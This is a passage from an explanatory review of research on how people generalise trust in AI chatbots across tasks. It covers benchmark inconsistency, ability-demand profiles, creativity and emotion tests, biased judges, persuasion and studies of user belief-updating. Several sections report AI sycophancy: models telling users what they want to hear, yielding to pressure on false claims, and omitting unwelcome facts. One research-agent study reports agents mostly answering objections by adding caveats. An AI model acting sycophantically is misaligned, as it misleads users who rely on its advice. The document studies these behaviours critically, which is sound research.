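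The median model got 37% of MMLU questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. The share was 55% on a test of common misconceptions and 20 to 24% on two mathematics tests and a test of software tool use. Randomness in generating replies explains only part of this inconsistency. On the misconceptions test, two replies from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

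Suppose one model answers half of all questions correctly in every wording and the other half incorrectly in every wording, while a second answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Both average 50%. Given five wordings of a question, the first model has a 50% chance of getting at least one right and the same chance of getting all five right. For the second model, those chances are 97% and 3%. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, and in 53% of them the better model depended on whether one success in five was enough or all five were required.

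The programmer judges the chatbot by the more forgiving standard when she writes code. If its program fails her tests, she rephrases the request and tries again, and she remembers that it worked in the end. She can't test its advice about heart drugs, so she would probably act on the first answer. Judging from her experience with code, she would therefore overestimate how often a single medical answer is right, even if the chatbot is equally able in both fields.

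Wording affected the models' ranking less, as accuracy on the original wording and average accuracy over all wordings put them in almost the same order. Most of the models were small or old, and a language model wrote the alternative questions, so leading models answering real users may be steadier or less steady than these figures suggest.

### Research engineering and research judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found sharply uneven performance within single projects. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table no longer resemble the old. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented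 graphics processors to produce a publishable paper on each question. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for things like a fault in the surrounding software, a longer deadline and a request for clearer writing. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the first project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the second, the agent concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections before the agents finished, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

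Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering thought the agents would get stuck on errors, so even specialists misjudged where the agents would fail.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. But neither paper scored close to acceptance, and repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures. A user who sees an agent run experiments flawlessly has little evidence that it can identify which experiments would settle the question.

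### Whether the gaps close

One reply is that any list of weaknesses goes out of date. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The 62.7% score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% that day with a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory of the game. A user who dismissed language models in March for failing at these puzzles would have been badly wrong by September.

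Whether this makes undiscovered gaps rarer depends on how developers close the known ones. In Gans's model, adding known points everywhere shrinks every gap in proportion. He stresses that the unevenness survives, since the gap around a task is still, on average, twice as long as the average gap. But his formulas imply that serious failures become much rarer for a user whose standard stays the same. If the AI's average error equals the largest error she can accept, so that it is only just worth using, about 38% of her tasks have an error above that limit. Doubling the density of known points cuts this share to 12%, and doubling it again cuts it to about 1%. If she responds to each doubling by handing over tasks that tolerate only half as much error, the share stays at 38%.

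Repairing one gap at a time is different because it leaves undiscovered gaps in place. Suppose the line has ten gaps of length 8 and ten of length 2, and testers have found three of the long ones. The developer fills those three and the next test shows no failures, but the seven long gaps that nobody found still cover 56% of the line.

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the environments it uses to score models private, so the gain probably reflects skill at this kind of puzzle rather than memorised solutions. It is weaker evidence of improvement on other kinds of task. Faghih and colleagues' comparisons of models before and after a change are more informative, because they cover questions that nobody had singled out as weaknesses. On school mathematics, moving to a larger model made 24% of questions easier to get right across wordings and 5% harder. But switching on extended reasoning in Alibaba's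 Qwen3 models made 25% of MMLU questions easier and 32% harder, although accuracy fell by only 3 points. These results contradict Gans's assumption that an improved model is never worse at any task. Larger models seem to have fewer gaps, but a new release can have gaps that its predecessor didn't, and users can't identify them from their experience with the old model.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

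If subject labels are a poor guide to where a model will fail, the demands of the task itself may be a better one. ADeLe (short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels") has 18 scales for abilities such as reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. Experts wrote a rubric for each scale, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question requires. A model's results on rated questions show the level at which it starts to fail on each scale. To predict its success on a new question, ADeLe compares those levels with the question's ratings. (Prunty and colleagues adapted this method for their profiles.)

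A benchmark's label can be a poor guide to the abilities it tests. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities each one claims to test with those it actually tests, according to the scales. The two lists had nothing in common for nine of the benchmarks, including MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations.

The predictions were tested on 15 models using AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right received a higher prediction than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On new questions from tasks the predictor had learnt from, scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 and averaged 0.82. On tasks it had never seen, they ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 and averaged 0.80.

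The small drop between familiar and unfamiliar tasks matters most for trust transfer because it means a model's record in one field predicts its success in another, to the extent that both require the same abilities. A competition problem and the question about two heart drugs both require reasoning, so the programmer's evidence applies to that part of the drug question. It doesn't apply to the medical knowledge the question also requires, or to whether the chatbot will notice that she left out her father's kidney trouble.

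ADeLe's own developers reported these accuracy figures, which cover only models from early 2025 or before. Those models are old by current standards, and the developers call for an updated version. Even at 0.80, the prediction ranks the wrong answer above the right one in a fifth of such pairs, so it is better for choosing which answers to check than for deciding which to accept unchecked.

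## Advice in fields that have no answer key

ADeLe's developers could test their predictions on unfamiliar tasks because they knew the right answers. Nobody can run that test on the programmer's third question, whether to leave her job for the start-up. Measuring the correlation between models' abilities in mathematics and career advice would require scores for many models in both fields. Career advice has no scores, so applying the transfer coefficient of 0.7 to it is an assumption.

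In principle, researchers could score models' advice by randomly assigning thousands of people to receive advice from different models and comparing how their lives had gone, on average, five years later. But they would have to choose an outcome to compare, such as income or satisfaction, and few people would still be using those models by the time the study ended.

The assumption is more plausible when the advice draws on the same skills as the scored tasks, such as careful reasoning. It is less plausible when good advice depends on facts the model doesn't have, on the person's values, or on telling them something they don't want to hear. The closest evidence comes from fields where judges can at least compare replies.

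### Creative work

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 language models on 67 sets of creative tasks from earlier benchmarks, covering brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language and humour. Formulas scored most of the sets, and other language models judged about a third. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation between models across the six areas, and every area had a loading of at least 0.87 on it. A model that writes good metaphors is therefore likely to be good at brainstorming too.

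This factor overlaps with general ability. The models' creativity scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with Artificial Analysis's general index and 0.53 with its mathematics index. If the scores are jointly normal, the model with the higher general index is also the more creative in about 79% of pairs, and the one that is better at mathematics in about 68%. (The two figures cover different numbers of models, 74 and 53.)

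To check whether the creativity scores only reflected reasoning ability, Beaty and colleagues gave the models letter puzzles with shuffled alphabets, which a model can't solve by recalling familiar patterns. They subtracted the part of each creativity score that the puzzle results predicted and repeated the analysis. One factor still explained 76.8% of the variation in the adjusted scores.

This is weaker evidence of a separate ability than it sounds, because the control removed only what one set of puzzles measures. The puzzle scores had a correlation of 0.53 with creativity, so they accounted for only $0.53^2=28\%$ of its variation. If the shared 81.5% shrinks by 28% to 58.7% and the other 18.5% stays the same, the factor's share becomes $58.7/77.2=76\%$, almost exactly the reported figure.

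There is better evidence that creativity is partly a separate ability. Even the general index leaves about 40% of the variation in creativity unexplained, though some of that is measurement error. Asking 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" improved their scores about four times as much as switching on extended reasoning did in a different group of ten.

Creativity is also harder to measure than the single factor suggests. Beaty and colleagues ranked 80 of the models again on five other creative tasks, using formulas for novelty and diversity. The new ranking had a correlation of only 0.56 with the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last, and Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, rose from 69th to third.

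### Recognising emotions and responding to them

When the programmer asks about her job, she may also want some understanding of how she feels about it. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from 2025 in English and Chinese. One part of the test had an answer key written by experts, with tasks such as picking a character's emotion from a list of 62 or rating the severity of a suicide risk. In the other part, the models replied to people in distressing situations, and a judge model compared the replies in pairs. These comparisons produced Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent.

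These are the English results for five of the models:

| Model | Recognising and reasoning (% correct) | Rank of nine | Responding (Elo rating) | Rank of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4 | 1 | 1041 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8 | 2 | 949 | 8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 46.9 | 6 | 1263 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0 | 7 | 1164 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.8 | 9 | 891 | 9 |

In Chinese, GPT-5 again came second at recognising emotions and last at responding to them. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two parts is about −0.3 in both languages. The 95% interval is roughly −0.8 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be moderately positive, but it is unlikely to be as strong as the one between creativity and the general index.

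Responding well also takes more than one skill. In English, GPT-5 came second at helping people manage their emotions, defined in the test as giving specific, workable suggestions, but last at matching the person's tone and at sounding natural. Someone deciding whether to resign might prefer a stiff reply with good suggestions to a warm one without them.

Even the questions with an answer key partly measure agreement with the experts. In one, a best man has seen the groom behaving promiscuously, and the bride asks whether he has noticed anything. According to the key, he should advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts. Many sensible people would instead choose the option of suggesting that she talk to the groom, and a model that did the same would lose the point.

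The ratings for responding to distress and the creativity scores are both relative. A model's Elo rating depends on which models it faced, and Beaty and colleagues averaged each model's distance from the mean of the 83 models. These scores can therefore help us infer how models rank against each other, but not how good any of them is in absolute terms.

### How judges mislead

Lv and colleagues corrected for judges' preference for long replies by requiring replies of more than about 300 English words to win by a wider margin. But such a correction depends on an opinion about how long good advice should be.

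A judge model can also give higher scores to the kind of writing that models produce. Beaty and colleagues re-examined 718 short stories by people, GPT-3 and GPT-4. On a five-point scale, human raters gave GPT-4's stories an average of 2.94 and people's stories 2.93, while a GPT judge gave them 3.92 and 3.09. Beaty and colleagues' own judge, trained on other models' ratings, also scored GPT-4's stories higher than people's, by 0.51 points. This judge's scores hardly changed when they reworded 50 responses to other creative tasks in the opposite style while keeping the ideas. It may therefore give higher scores to the ideas that models tend to produce, though 50 responses are too few to rule out an effect of style.

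Using several judges doesn't solve this. Suppose that each judge's score is the sum of the true quality, a taste that all the judges share, and independent noise, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. The correlation between any two judges is then

$$\frac{1+1}{1+1+0.5}=0.8,$$

which looks reassuring. But each judge's correlation with true quality is only $1/\sqrt{2.5}=0.63$. Averaging any number of judges removes the noise and leaves the shared taste, so the correlation can't rise above $1/\sqrt2=0.71$. Beaty and colleagues estimated how strict each of their three judges was and corrected for it. That method relies on differences between judges, so it can't detect a preference they have in common.

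A shared taste among judges could also make separate skills look like one ability, because the same preference would raise or lower a model's score in every area. This might explain some of the creativity factor but not most of it, since the factor accounted for 73.6% of the variation on tasks scored by formulas, compared with 85.5% on tasks judged by models.

Human judges are fallible too, because they like agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated a chatbot as agreeing uncritically also tended to rate it as more empathetic (a correlation of 0.34), and they trusted it no less, though they did trust it less when they thought it was fawning. People seem to notice and discount open flattery but take uncritical agreement for understanding. A reward model trained on such judgments will reward agreement too.

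### Ability and disposition

Doing mathematics well is evidence of a model's *ability* (what it can do) but hardly of its *disposition* (what it tends to do). One disposition that matters for career advice is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked which measures of safety and honesty rise with general capability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component as its general capability. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and various safety measures, reversing some measures so that a higher score always meant safer behaviour.

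| Measure | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its replies to a rival's | 0.62 |
| Calibration error | Confidence matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

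(The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on the same questions.)

The measures at the top mostly test knowledge, and the two at the bottom test behaviour. More capable models tended to know more about ethics but were also more likely to go along with the user. With a correlation of −0.67, the more capable of two models was also the more sycophantic in about 74% of pairs. The correlation was almost the same among base models, which haven't been trained on human preferences, so that training can't be the whole explanation.

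Ren and colleagues warn against guessing which measures will rise with capability. Scores on one benchmark of social bias correlated with capability at 0.77 on questions that contained enough information to answer, and at −0.37 on questions that did not. The programmer's question about her job is closer to the second kind, because she will probably leave out something important.

Those models are from 2024 or earlier. Sycophancy still appears in newer results, even though models have improved. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), six models faced pressure to accept false claims, and all of them lost accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave way in 18% of cases and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, in 13%. GPT-4.1 may look more resistant only because it accepted 92.5% of statements as true before any pressure, which left little room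 to give way. But across the six models, the link between accepting statements at the start and giving way later was too weak to confirm this.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) studied several generations of Google's Gemini models. Sycophancy was low on average over 8,830 ratings, but more sycophantic replies tended to be less truthful (a correlation of 0.40). The same judge model scored both qualities in one step, so the link may partly reflect its general impression of each reply.

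A model's disposition can also change when its ability does not. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small open models a series of characters to play. Nine were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. A career-coaching app could run on the same model that solved the programmer's mathematics problems, with instructions to be warm and encouraging. Her evidence about the model's ability would still apply, but the app could be more sycophantic than the chatbot she knew.

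### When a convincing argument is weak evidence

If the programmer can't check a piece of advice, she will probably ask herself whether the argument convinces her. How useful this is depends on how much more often good advice convinces her than bad advice does. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{convinced})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{convinced})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{convinced}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{convinced}\mid\text{bad})}.$$

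Suppose a person starts with even odds that a piece of advice is good. A friend convinces her 60% of the time when his advice is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. The ratio of these rates is 3, so once he has convinced her, the chance that his advice is good is 75%. A very persuasive chatbot convinces her 90% of the time when its advice is good and 80% of the time when it is bad. The ratio is now 1.125, so the chance is only 53%. Praise from a sycophantic chatbot is also weak evidence, because the chatbot praises bad work almost as often as good work.

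Models are already very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in online studies rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by about 12.9. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in a separate experiment it raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

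The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

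The participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Someone who judged a chatbot's advice by how informative it felt would give it credit for false claims.

Everyday advice from a chatbot differs from this study, in which the researchers had told the models to persuade and the participants had little at stake. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey. That decline may not help someone who resigns the day after the conversation. But the same flow of information could help her if the claims were accurate, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

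### Taking one piece of advice apart

The best case for transferring trust to career advice is that much of it consists of facts and reasoning that someone can check. Suppose the programmer earns £70,000, the start-up offers £52,000 plus shares, and the chatbot recommends that she accept for the reasons below (the figures are invented).

| Part of the advice | How she can check it | What the chatbot's mathematics record adds |
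|---|---|---|
| Over three years she gives up £54,000. Her shares would be worth £200,000 if the company were sold, so the chance of a sale must be above 27%. | Redo the arithmetic | A lot |
| She keeps her shares if she leaves after two years. | Read the contract or ask a lawyer | Something, since reading a contract takes careful reasoning |
| The company has enough cash for 14 months. | Ask to see the accounts | Little |
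| The chance of a sale within three years is 35%. | Look at how well the chatbot has forecast similar events | Little |
| More interesting work is worth the risk to her. | Only she can judge | Nothing |

She can check the first three parts before she decides. The chatbot may well do the calculation more reliably than most of her friends would, and her experience with its mathematics gives her good reason to expect that. To this extent, the advice is as reliable as the skills she has already seen.

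The recommendation also depends on the forecast. At a 35% chance of a sale, she gains £16,000 on average by leaving, but if the chatbot is overconfident and the true chance is 20%, she loses £14,000 on average. Her own preferences matter just as much, and mathematical skill can't determine them. If she would pay £10,000 a year for more interesting work, the chance of a sale only has to be above $(54-30)/200=12\%$, and she should leave on either forecast.

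She can also check only what the chatbot mentioned. Investors may have the right to take their money out first when a company is sold, which could leave her shares worth much less than £200,000, or nothing. A reply that left this out could be bad advice even if every fact in it were right. Sycophancy is hardest to notice in this form, because a chatbot can give her only reasons to do what she already wants without making a false claim.

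She can test for this by asking the same question in two new conversations, saying in one that she is keen to leave and in the other that she would rather stay. If the recommendation changes with the preference she expresses, it isn't evidence of which job is better for her.

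## How people generalise from what they have seen an AI do

In the running example, the programmer was warranted in raising her confidence in the chatbot's medical answers from 55% to 69%. Several research groups have measured how much people actually change their confidence by showing them an AI's answers to some questions and asking how well they expect it to do on others.

### Why the inference works for people

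Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly work out a restaurant bill, because calculus depends on arithmetic and students practise arithmetic for years before they reach differential equations. People's scores on mental tests also tend to go together, even when the abilities tested don't build on each other. So it makes sense to take a colleague's success at a hard task as a sign of wide competence, and a silly mistake as evidence against it.

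Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of thinking the Ability Model, which gives each person one level of ability and each task one level of difficulty. Success on a harder task is stronger evidence of high ability, and failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of low ability. The statistical models that examiners use to estimate students' proficiency have the same properties.

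Suppose that a test-taker is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one gets 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and a weak one gets 80% and 10%. After one answer, Bayes' rule gives these chances that she is strong:

| What she does | Strong test-takers who do this | Weak test-takers who do this | Chance that she is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an easy question right | 95% | 80% | 54% |
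| Gets a hard question right | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Gets a hard question wrong | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Gets an easy question wrong | 5% | 20% | 20% |

The same reasoning misleads when a system's errors don't track how hard people find the questions. Suppose a strong chatbot gets 90% of questions right and a weak one 70%, on easy and hard questions alike. If the chance that a chatbot is strong starts at 50%, one right answer raises it to 56% and one wrong answer lowers it to 25%. Someone who used the table above would become far too confident that the chatbot is strong after seeing it answer one hard question correctly.

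### What one answer changes

Vafa and colleagues define a *human generalization function*, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after she has seen its answer to another. To measure it, they asked people online, without naming any model, how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them a model's answer to a second question, and asked again about the first. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks, 57 of them in MMLU and the rest in a set of problems chosen to be hard for language models.

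In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most pairs changed nobody's mind. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to spot the pairs most likely to change beliefs, and used more of those in each new round. They ended up with 18,972 judgements. The pairs that change beliefs are predictable from their text. Given one pair that changed most people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT picked out the right one 81% of the time. A rule that knew only whether the model's answer had been correct managed 60%. (The test pairs came from the two extremes of BERT's own earlier predictions, so it would probably do worse on random pairs.)

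The predicted pattern resembles the way people judge each other. If a model gets a chemistry question wrong, people expect it to do worse on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change how well they expect it to do arithmetic. A right answer to a simple question about colour barely changes what they expect on a hard chemistry question, though a wrong answer is more likely to change it.

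Leaving a belief unchanged looks like a failure to learn, but a single answer carries little information. Suppose chatbots average $\mu$ in both mathematics and medicine, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each and a correlation of $r$ between the two. One answer to a mathematics question then warrants these changes in expected medical accuracy:

$$\text{after a right answer: }+\frac{r\sigma^2}{\mu},\qquad\text{after a wrong answer: }-\frac{r\sigma^2}{1-\mu}.$$

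With the programmer's figures (an expected accuracy of 55%, a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.7 between fields), a right answer in one field should raise the estimate of the AI's accuracy in another by 1.3 points, and a wrong answer should lower it by 1.6. Someone who sees the AI solve one equation and leaves her estimate for heart drugs unchanged is off by about a point.

The formula also suggests that people are right to take mistakes more seriously than successes. The warranted change in belief after a mistake is $\mu/(1-\mu)$ times as large as after a success, or nine times as large for a system that is right 90% of the time. BERT predicted a change of belief after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones, though both figures are probably too high for random pairs because BERT was trained on a sample with a high proportion of changes.

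### The questions people choose to ask

People's beliefs about a model determine what they use it for. Vafa and colleagues define *human-deployed performance* as the share of right answers on the questions people choose to give a model. The Ability Model explains why this performance suffers in their calculus example, where a user sees a model solve multivariable calculus and assumes that it can also do the easier single-variable kind, at which it always fails. If she had first seen it fail at single-variable calculus, she would probably not have tried it on multivariable calculus, where it could have helped her.

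For any two models of which one answers everything the other does and more, Vafa and colleagues prove that some pattern of human choices makes the better model perform worse. The proof shows that a reversal is always possible, but how often one happens depends on what people actually believe. To estimate this, the researchers compared BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. Their score credits belief in a right answer and doubt about a wrong one, with more weight on the wrong answers when mistakes cost more. Each weight corresponds to a threshold of confidence for acting, the same threshold as in the rule $C/(B+C)$. These are the scores for three of the models:

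| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at a 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The bottom row only weakly supports that conclusion. At a 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to one minus the confidence people would have had in those answers. That confidence was a little over 60% for every model. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is about a point, and it comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. A user who needed 99% confidence also would not act on an answer she thought 60% likely to be right. The level of confidence is more informative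 than the ranking of the models, because people would have expected each model to correctly answer most of the questions it got wrong.

Some of these mistakes are hard to foresee. Llama-2 70B correctly followed players swapping positions in one football puzzle, which made people more confident that it would solve a second puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got the second one wrong. A user could make this mistake even within a single field.

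### Expecting an AI to be good at everything

People also start with different expectations of machines than of other people. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either another person or "an AI system". The AI's scores came from versions of two language-model systems, UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, which the researchers chose so that the AI was as accurate on each topic as the people it stood in for.

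Workers who received no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves, and another person only 0.8 points above. Other workers saw the real scores after every set, and they adjusted their ratings quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 15 rounds of feedback, those paired with a strong partner rated the AI about 0.6 points higher than the person, although the two had done similarly well. This is an error of about five percentage points in the level inference.

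Kelly and colleagues report that people expect an AI's performance to vary less than a person's from one type of problem to another. They conclude that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

This expectation is partly right when it is used to rank models. Across a wide range of models, scores on different kinds of benchmark correlate at about 0.7, compared with at most 0.50 for people's scores on different mental tests. But this doesn't mean that one model is about equally good at everything, because individual models' abilities are very uneven. The experiment can't show how badly that belief would mislead users of a real model, because its AI had been matched to people topic by topic.

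### Carrying a belief to the next task

In a preregistered experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 American adults completed 7,200 trials across three tasks with one simulated assistant, whose answers the researchers had written in advance. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, in one of six possible orders. In every trial, they either answered themselves or delegated to the assistant, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

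People's confidence in the assistant carried over from one task to the next. Those who finished one task with ten points more confidence began the next with about three points more, or four in a simpler analysis that did not adjust for some people being optimistic throughout. The assistant's accuracy on the earlier task affected their confidence at the start of the next only through the impression it left.

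The researchers' benchmark was a full reset between tasks, so they count any carry-over as a departure from rationality. Carry-over did mislead people in the experiment, because a high score on one task predicted a lower score on the next. After the task where the assistant was right 90% of the time, people moved to one where it was right 30% or 60% of the time, an average of 45%. After the 30% task, the assistant's accuracy on the next task averaged 75%.

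But the participants couldn't have known that. Outside the laboratory, a system that is good at one thing is usually better at others, and if accuracy varies equally in both fields, the warranted carry-over is $r$ times the difference in confidence. At a correlation of 0.7, a ten-point difference should carry over as seven points, so three or four is too little. Among current models of similar strength, where the correlation may be 0.44 or 0.17, three or four points could be about right or too much. The experiment can't show which of these applies, because its assistant was a script and has no correlation with other models.

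Within each task, people corrected their beliefs too slowly. The ideal step after the $t$-th answer is

$$\frac{f_t-m_{t-1}}{n_0+t},$$

where $f_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $m_{t-1}$ is the ideal belief just before it, and $n_0$ is the number of past answers that the person's starting belief is worth. Biswas and colleagues worked out $n_0$ by asking people in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 70% and says 73% and 64% has a belief worth about ten past answers.

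People adjusted their beliefs about half as much as this formula recommends. Suppose the person who starts at 70% sees the assistant answer ten grammar questions and get three right. Her ideal belief is $(7+3)/20=50\%$. If she adjusts half as much, she ends at 60%, twice the assistant's real accuracy of 30%. The true fraction may be somewhat higher than half, because people's answers to hypothetical questions are noisy and the noise lowers this estimate.

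The programmer has less chance to correct herself than the participants, who saw the right answer after every trial. She doesn't see the right answer after asking about her father's drugs, so any confidence she brings from mathematics remains.

### From belief to delegation

People who thought the assistant was more accurate delegated to it more, and people who were more confident in their own ability delegated less. Belief in the assistant's accuracy had the larger effect, with the log odds of delegating rising by about 1.7 as that belief went from 0% to 100%.

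Combining the two results gives an estimate of how much trust transfer would change behaviour. If two people finish the first task 40 points apart, they begin the second about 12 points apart, which shifts the log odds of delegating by $0.12\times1.7=0.2$. If the more doubtful person delegates half the time, the other does so 55% of the time. This calculation assumes the associations are causal, which is plausible for beliefs but not certain.

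Users' starting beliefs also depend on their general trust in automation. Their first estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 8.4 points higher for each extra point of that trust on a five-point scale, a difference as large as the effect of a 28-point difference in confidence after the previous task. Trust transfer therefore doesn't account for all of a trusting user's extra confidence, since some of it was there before she saw any mathematics.

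### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone solved.

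People overestimated how much ChatGPT's success would depend on how hard a problem is for humans. When 911 participants predicted its performance, they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated its success on the easy ones by roughly 8 points and underestimated it on the hard ones by 17. Other participants predicted the success of a random person. Their predictions fell twice as steeply with difficulty, and in that case human difficulty was a good guide.

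The researchers then revealed one of ChatGPT's answers and asked again about a different, hard problem. Success on a hard problem raised confidence more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered it more than failure on a hard one. By their estimates, a success on a problem that 87% of adults fail raised belief by about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% fail. Since difficulty told nothing about ChatGPT's success on these problems, the warranted difference was zero. (Because the problem people were predicting was always hard, some of them may simply have reasoned from one hard problem to another.)

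People may be more justified in judging newer models by how hard a task is for humans, since models fail more often on METR's tasks that take people longer. But the time a person needs is still only a rough guide to which tasks a model will fail.

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a mistake. A typical user knows little about what a system was trained on, so judging it as she would judge a person gives her a starting point. Learning about each task separately would involve fewer false assumptions but require many more observations. Which approach is better depends on how closely the tasks the system fails at match those people find hard.

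### All or nothing

A person who judges an AI by a single level of ability tends to use it for everything or for nothing. When it beats people on hard tasks, she infers that it is more able than people and gives it the easy tasks too. When it does worse than people on easy tasks, she stops giving it the hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can't settle on using it for only one kind of task, even when that is best. Using it for nothing is always stable, because she sees none of its work and has no reason to change her mind.

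They tested this with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI solved 66% of both. Participants made 60 practice decisions about whom to give a problem to, seeing each result, then chose who would solve ten problems from each set. Half of them met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and the other half met it as a black box. These are the expected numbers of right answers out of 20:

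| Choice | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for both | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for both | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for easy, AI for hard | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Of those who met Morgan, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% of those who met the black box. The best choice was to split the work, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did. The groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier round with about 300 people, the black-box group was also less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. The researchers think many people in that round misjudged which set was harder, and they labelled the sets more clearly the second time.

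Trusting the AI too widely was the less harmful error here. Trusting it with everything led to 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20, while refusing to use it at all led to 4.3 fewer. With a serious bleed at stake instead of a mathematics problem, trusting it too widely could easily be the worse error.

### One silly error

Dreyfuss and Raux found that distrust spread in the same way in a test of Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. The 905 participants had young children or were expecting or hoping to have a child. Dewey answers each question with the closest match from a set of answers that people have already checked, so when the match is wrong, it gives good advice about something else.

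Every participant saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. For one group, the useless answers were close to what was asked. For example, a parent asked which brand of child's car seat to buy, and the answer explained where in the car to install one. For the other group, the useless answers were odd, such as a comparison of baby-food brands in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless.

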